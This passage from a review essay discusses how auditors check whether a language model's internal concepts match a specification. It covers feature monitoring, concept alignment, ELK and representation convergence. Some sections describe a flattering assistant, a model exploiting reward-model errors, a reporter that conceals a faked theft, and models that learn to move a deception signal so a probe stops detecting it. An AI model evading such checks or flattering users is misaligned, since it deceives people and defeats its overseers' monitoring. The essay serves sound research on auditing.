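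A language model that judged both kinds of list preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

Averaging could make rare harmful acts harder to find. A feature that is strongly active on only one token out of 300 barely changes the average. The monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview would catch it because it used each feature's highest activation. An auditor could use averaged features for an overview and ordinary ones to look for brief events.

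Developers' assessments have kept changing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, including its analysis of the model's internals and a "goal-guarding" evaluation, which tests whether a model tries to protect its goals from training.

### How these searches differ from a full concept check

These searches start from different places, so they are likely to miss different things. None of them compares a model's concepts with a full specification.

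| Search | Starting point | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking features by their change after fine-tuning | An earlier version of the model | Faults that both versions share |
| Tracing a strange behaviour to active features | A symptom that someone has noticed | Faults with no visible symptom |
| Describing activations in text | Chosen points in a transcript | Anything active at other points |
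| Monitoring selected features during training | A list of feared concepts | Harmful concepts that nobody listed, and wanted concepts that are missing |

Monitoring comes closest to a concept check, because it starts from a list of concepts the model should not use. A full specification would also list the concepts it should use. Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that these matter too, since features for refusal and crisis response weakened in their misaligned models. An auditor watching only for deception or manipulation could miss this change.

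Wang and colleagues found that sarcasm could make a model malicious, though few people would have listed it beforehand as a concept to fear. Comparing versions of a model with a feature ranking or a crosscoder can suggest such unexpected concepts, but an auditor then has to decide whether each one is harmful and in which situations.

An entry for a language model might allow the concept of deception to influence the model's answer when a user asks whether an email is a scam, but not its reports on its own work. An auditor could test this with pairs of transcripts, one with an accurate report and one with a report that conceals a mistake, and then steer the relevant features in both directions. This tests only one concept in one situation, so auditors would need to start with the uses where a mistake would do the most damage.

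## Does matching concepts show that a model is aligned?

A model can pass a concept check and still do things its designers would reject, so a good match is not enough to show that the model is aligned. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow. It defines value alignment as an ongoing process of expressing abstract values and putting them into practice in different contexts. For a single model, a narrower definition is easier to test: the model is aligned if it acts on the goals its designers intend, including in situations they did not foresee.

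### Inferring goals with the wrong concepts

People use concepts to pursue what they value, so a model that misunderstands those concepts may misread the values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) made this argument precise for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers what a person wants by watching them act. The learner usually assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world, but people often plan with a simplified one, which Rane and colleagues call a construal.

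In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. A learner that assumes she does know will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

If R is what Alice wants, ζ is the route she takes and T describes what each action really does, the standard learner calculates

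P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) × P(R)

Rane and colleagues' learner also infers Alice's construal, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose the learner sees three trips. On two of them, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and Alice goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third, the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. Assume 95% of the time she picks the best place she thinks she can reach.

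| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes or no | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |

If both preferences are equally likely at the start, the standard learner doesn't use the middle row and gives the bakery a probability of 5%. A learner that assigns a 50% chance to Alice knowing about the buildings averages the first two rows, which gives 0.430, and gives the bakery a probability of about 90%.

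Rane and colleagues ran this comparison in three simulated mazes, where blue blocks stood for buildings and lighter squares in the blocks, called notches, let a person through. Some simulated people used the notches, while others treated every block as solid. In the case that resembles Alice's, the standard learner was confident but wrong, while the joint learner was right.

They also showed the routes to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred. The participants were right 98–99% of the time in three of the four cases and 70% in the hard one. Their answers correlated more closely with the joint learner's (0.970) than with the standard learner's (0.757), but each correlation comes from only four cases. The instructions warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can take another person's construal into account, but not that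 they would do so unprompted.

The paper also gives a limit on how much ignoring the construal can cost:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

The gap is the difference in long-run reward between what the two learners would do. R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. D, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the largest disagreement between T and T̃ about any action. Mistaking a door for a wall gives D = 2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the formula then limits the gap to 180, but the total reward can only lie between −10 and 10, so the gap could never exceed 20. The formula allows for a large loss but doesn't show that one occurs, so the mazes are better evidence.

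The best reply is that the successful learner represents the unlocked buildings and allows for Alice not knowing about them, so it doesn't share her construal. The result therefore supports the claim that a model has to be able to represent how people see a situation, even if its own representation differs, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. A model that could not tell locked buildings from unlocked ones would fail with either formula, because it could not represent the right hypothesis.

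### Shared words and shared concepts

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that shared values are not enough if concepts differ. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want equal shares may therefore disagree about whether a split is fair. The essay also mentions a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because its software had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. An instruction to avoid pedestrians is little use to a system that lacks this concept.

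Fluent language doesn't show that a model shares human concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the speaker does would fit both translations. The essay concludes that mutual understanding requires a shared conceptual structure, and that nobody knows whether training on human feedback, which rewards behaviour, gives a model human-like concepts.

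However, Quine's argument also applies to people, who mostly manage to cooperate. The essay accepts this and sets its standard at the level of understanding that people reach with each other, partly by correcting misunderstandings as they talk. The argument also applies to concept checks, since an auditor who names a component from 30 images faces the linguist's problem that many meanings fit the same examples.

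The case for requiring a model to share its designers' concepts is strongest for concepts that appear in its goal. For example, a model that must avoid pedestrians has to recognise them wherever they cross.

### The right concepts with the wrong goal

A good match doesn't determine what a model does with its concepts. In the mazes, two of the simulated people understood the notches equally well, but one headed for the pink goal and the other for the yellow one. *Concept Alignment* itself points out that people share much of how they see the world and still disagree about values, sometimes violently.

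The same thing could happen with two AI assistants that choose between reports by adding up weighted concepts:

score = w₁ × (the user is pleased) + w₂ × (the report is accurate)

Suppose an honest report on a failed project scores 0.3 for pleasing the user and 1 for accuracy, while a flattering report scores 1 for pleasing the user and 0.3 for accuracy.

| Assistant | w₁ | w₂ | Honest report | Flattering report | Choice |
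|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.44 | Honest |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.86 | Flattering |

An inventory would list the same two concepts for both assistants and show a perfect match with the specification. Better concepts could even make assistant B worse, because it could identify more precisely what pleases people. Similarly, the model in Anthropic's hidden-objective game had to represent reward models' errors accurately to exploit them.

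A defender of concept checks can reply that a full specification also covers how a model uses its concepts. The reply is fair in this example, because an auditor who measured the weights would tell the two assistants apart. The auditor would need to intervene on each concept to establish which outputs it affects and in which direction, because the concept unit tests showed that a network can have a concept without relying on it.

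Even then, the auditor would have measured the weights only in the situations tested. A model might favour accuracy when there are signs that somebody will check the report, and flattery otherwise. To learn about goals, the auditor has to find situations in which the intended goal and a plausible rival would lead to different actions, and see which action the model takes. The auditor could use a failed project, since both assistants would describe a successful one honestly. Real models may also have no short list of weights to read. A goal could be spread across many components or depend on the context, in which case no entry in the inventory would correspond to it.

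### Concepts that people lack

A model may also do well because its concepts differ from ours. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Their method had five steps:

1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
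2. For each position, record the network's activations along the line of play that AlphaZero chooses, z⁺, and along a worse line, z⁻.
3. Find a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible for which v · z⁺ is at least as high as v · z⁻ at every step. This is a candidate concept.
4. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right move in positions showing the concept. Train it on some of these positions and test it on others, to see whether the concept is teachable.
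5. Keep the concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct v better than directions from human games do.

Excluding concepts that an earlier version already knew removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the last step removed 27.1% of the rest. That last step tests whether a concept is typical of the positions in human games, so it can't establish that no person has ever had the idea.

One surviving concept involved a bishop move that provokes Black into advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where a grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The resulting position favours White only because the pawn has moved.

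Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

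On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the spread in these counts implies at least 0.3. The improvement is still more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned, because, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, they may simply have started to look for stranger moves. The study compared the AI students with others trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved less, but it had no such control for the grandmasters.

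So some of AlphaZero's best ideas would have counted as unexpected under a specification that contained only human chess concepts. Requiring a full match would make the program weaker. But people fully understand AlphaZero's goal, which is to win under the rules of chess, and only its means are unfamiliar. This suggests a compromise in which a model must share the human concepts that define its goals and limits, but may use others to reach those goals.

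That compromise won't suit every use. *Concept Alignment* says that moves no human would make can be highly desirable when people want discoveries, but that unpredictable behaviour in a self-driving car could be catastrophic. Unfamiliar methods are also harder to supervise, because people can't easily tell whether a method breaks a limit.

### Telling a discovery from a fault

If teaching a concept to another network improves its predictions, that alone doesn't show whether the concept is a discovery or a fault. For example, a network taught to look for the hospital's label on X-rays would get better at predicting pneumonia on new images from the same two hospitals.

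| Question | AlphaZero's bishop move | The hospital's label |
|---|---|---|
| Does it improve results on new cases from the same source? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it help elsewhere? | Yes, since the rules of chess are the same everywhere | No, a third hospital may use other labels |
| Is the measured result the real goal? | Yes, the aim is to win | No, the aim is to diagnose the patient |
| Does the specification forbid it? | No | Yes |

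Most unexpected concepts will be harder to classify. Suppose the X-ray classifier responds to a faint pattern near the diaphragm that no radiologist recognises, and the pattern also predicts pneumonia at a third hospital. It might be an unknown sign of disease, or it might come from a type of scanner that all three hospitals use. To find out, researchers could scan the same patients on a different type of scanner and confirm the diagnoses without X-rays. Until then, they should classify the pattern only as unexpected.

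Designers might reject even a real sign of disease as evidence. For example, they might forbid a classifier to use a patient's race even if race predicts the diagnosis in every setting. People therefore have to decide the last row of the table, since experiments on the network can't settle it.

### Concepts that agree until the inputs change

Two concepts can give the same answer on every tested input and differ on new ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, and tried them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns.

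The accuracy of the best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network's much weaker play in Chess960 than in standard chess supports this conclusion. But they had only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, and the probes may be partly responsible for the drop, because they may have learned each concept's usual surroundings, as the probes for "horse" did.

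#### When the model's picture of the world changes

A model's concept can also stop matching the intended one because the model learns something new. LessWrong's *ontology identification*, a page on an online forum about AI and rationality, illustrates this with a machine that has to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and the machine's goal is based on the number of objects in its model of the world that fit this definition.

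Then the machine discovers nuclear physics. The basic objects in its best model of the world are now protons, neutrons and electrons, not carbon atoms, so the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. A person would say that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, but the page gives no general formula for carrying a goal over to a new model like this.

The translation can also require a choice of values. For example, carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two more neutrons. Whether a diamond made of it should count as a diamond depends on why people wanted diamonds. The page compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which can't be answered from knowledge of the chimpanzee's brain alone.

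The diamond machine is an extreme case, and a language model's training text already states that carbon has six protons. The problem seems more realistic for a concept such as "harm", where people haven't agreed on the difficult cases. According to the page, trouble should also start well before a system discovers any new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent the same thing. A model that matches its specification can therefore stop matching it during further training, so auditors need to repeat the check.

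#### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a related problem in which a model has information that people can't see. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. The designers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

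Designers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's calculations. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
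| Nobody enters | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss and training does not favor the honest one. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 videos, the direct translator's answers differ from 20 labels, while a perfect human simulator's answers match them all.

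In a concept check, a component that appears to mean "the diamond is there" may really mean "a person would think the diamond is there". Staging some thefts with faked videos would add the third row to the data. Christiano and colleagues consider several such ways of enriching the data and argue that none solves the problem, because a capable AI could find tricks that people can neither stage nor recognise.

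An auditor could also change the network's representation of the diamond's position without changing the predicted video. If the answer changes, the reporter probably isn't a human simulator. But the auditor first has to find that representation, and telling it apart from a representation of the diamond's appearance requires examples in which the diamond isn't where it appears to be.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

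### Do capable learners converge on the same concepts?

These problems would be less serious if most capable models learned human concepts anyway, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. According to Wentworth, a researcher who developed the idea, abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that matters far away from it. For instance, someone catching a ball needs to know its position and speed, but not the motion of each molecule. Under the hypothesis, such summaries are usually short, most human concepts are such summaries, and many different minds will learn roughly the same ones.

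*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* provides some of the best evidence that models and people converge on the same concepts. AlphaZero was trained without human games or any reward for human-like play, but researchers could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from its activations. It seems to have learned these concepts from the structure of the game alone. However, it also learned concepts unfamiliar to people, which shows that convergence has limits.

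Lomasov and colleagues found that probes for human concepts were 70–85% accurate in the early layers of the network they studied, but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. They interpret this drop as a drift towards an alien way of thinking. It could also mean that late layers discard information about the board once the network has nearly selected a move.

#### Measuring similarity between networks

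Other evidence comes from comparing whole networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews findings that networks with different designs, training data and tasks learn similar representations, and that the similarity grows with the networks' size and performance. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

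However, some of this growth comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Wide networks, which have many activations per layer, can look similar by chance. CKA, a popular similarity measure, is about d / (d + n) for two sets of unrelated random activations, where d is the number of activations and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 activations and 0.8 for 4,000. Deep networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match among them tends to be higher.

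Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its activations for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other network's activations for a bridge. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance. They then counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled pairs rarely exceeded.

After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity between image and language networks largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. By chance, two networks would share on average only k / (n − 1) of an input's k nearest neighbours among n inputs, or about 1% for the ten nearest of 1,000. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the overall and neighbour-based measures differ in what they compare as well as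 in scale, so their different results may not simply reflect a difference between global and local similarity.

Agreement between two networks about which examples are neighbours is encouraging but limited. Both may place one ox near another and still disagree about which unusual animals count as oxen, and alignment problems are likely to arise in those unusual cases.

#### Converging on what?

Different networks can also learn the same mistake. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests that a trained network's internal structure may mainly reflect the structure of its data, and data contains misleading patterns as well as real ones. For example, ResNet50v2 and VGG-16 both appeared to use carts to recognise oxen. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation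 for a concept if they lack a better account of what a representation is about.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that models trained on different languages converge on shared structure. It suggests that human speakers converge partly because their communities have similar surroundings, needs and goals. For example, many cultures may share parts of the concept "parent" because they have similar family structures. This explanation gives less reason to expect an AI system to form the concept by itself, since it has no family and may have different needs. A language model can learn the concept from human writing, but this would show only that it had learned from people.

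The theory is also unfinished. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review, proves several of the agenda's theorems but criticises its progress and relevance to alignment. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) still describes the extent of convergence as unclear. On this evidence, auditors can reasonably expect a capable model to have concepts close to "tree" or "knight outpost". They have much less reason to expect this for "fairness" or "consent", whose boundaries depend on what people care about.

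### Training a model to pass the check

A check is most informative when nothing in training has pushed the model to pass it. Suppose developers train a model with a penalty whenever a deception probe responds. In a layer with two neurons, the probe's direction is (1, 0), and the model's activations are (2, 0) when it is about to deceive someone. Training can lower the penalty by making the model honest, or by moving the deception signal to the second neuron, giving (0, 2), and adjusting the later layers to read it from there. The probe's score falls from 2 to 0 in both cases.

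An auditor who trained a new probe would find the signal in its new place. A non-linear encoding would be harder to find, and training might push the model towards one if the developers kept replacing the probe.

Leakage in concept bottleneck models is experimental evidence of something similar, because the concept loss is in effect a concept check built into training. The designers wanted the concept scores to be meaningful, but leakage arose simply because it improved the models' answers. The pruned melanoma classifier is a weaker parallel, since nobody trained it against the check.

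The evidence about reporters like the one in the vault consists of arguments. Christiano and colleagues' research group, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discusses one type of proposal. A human simulator uses only the video, so its answers might vary less than an honest reporter's. Developers could therefore reward answers that are hard to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers as required without becoming more honest, by using that internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

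Training against a check can make a pass weaker evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 20% of candidate models have a serious fault, and a check passes all the sound models but misses 10% of the faulty ones. About 2.4% of the models that pass are then faulty (0.02 / 0.82). If training against the check teaches faulty models to evade it, so that it misses 60% of them, the share rises to 13% (0.12 / 0.92), even though the reports would look the same.

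Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some checks out of training and using different examples and methods for them. When a check gives a warning, they can also correct the training data or task that caused the fault instead of penalising the component that revealed it. This puts less direct pressure on the model to hide the concept, but some pressure remains. If developers retrain a model until it passes and release only that version, they are still selecting for passing the checks, and each attempt gives a faulty model another chance to pass.
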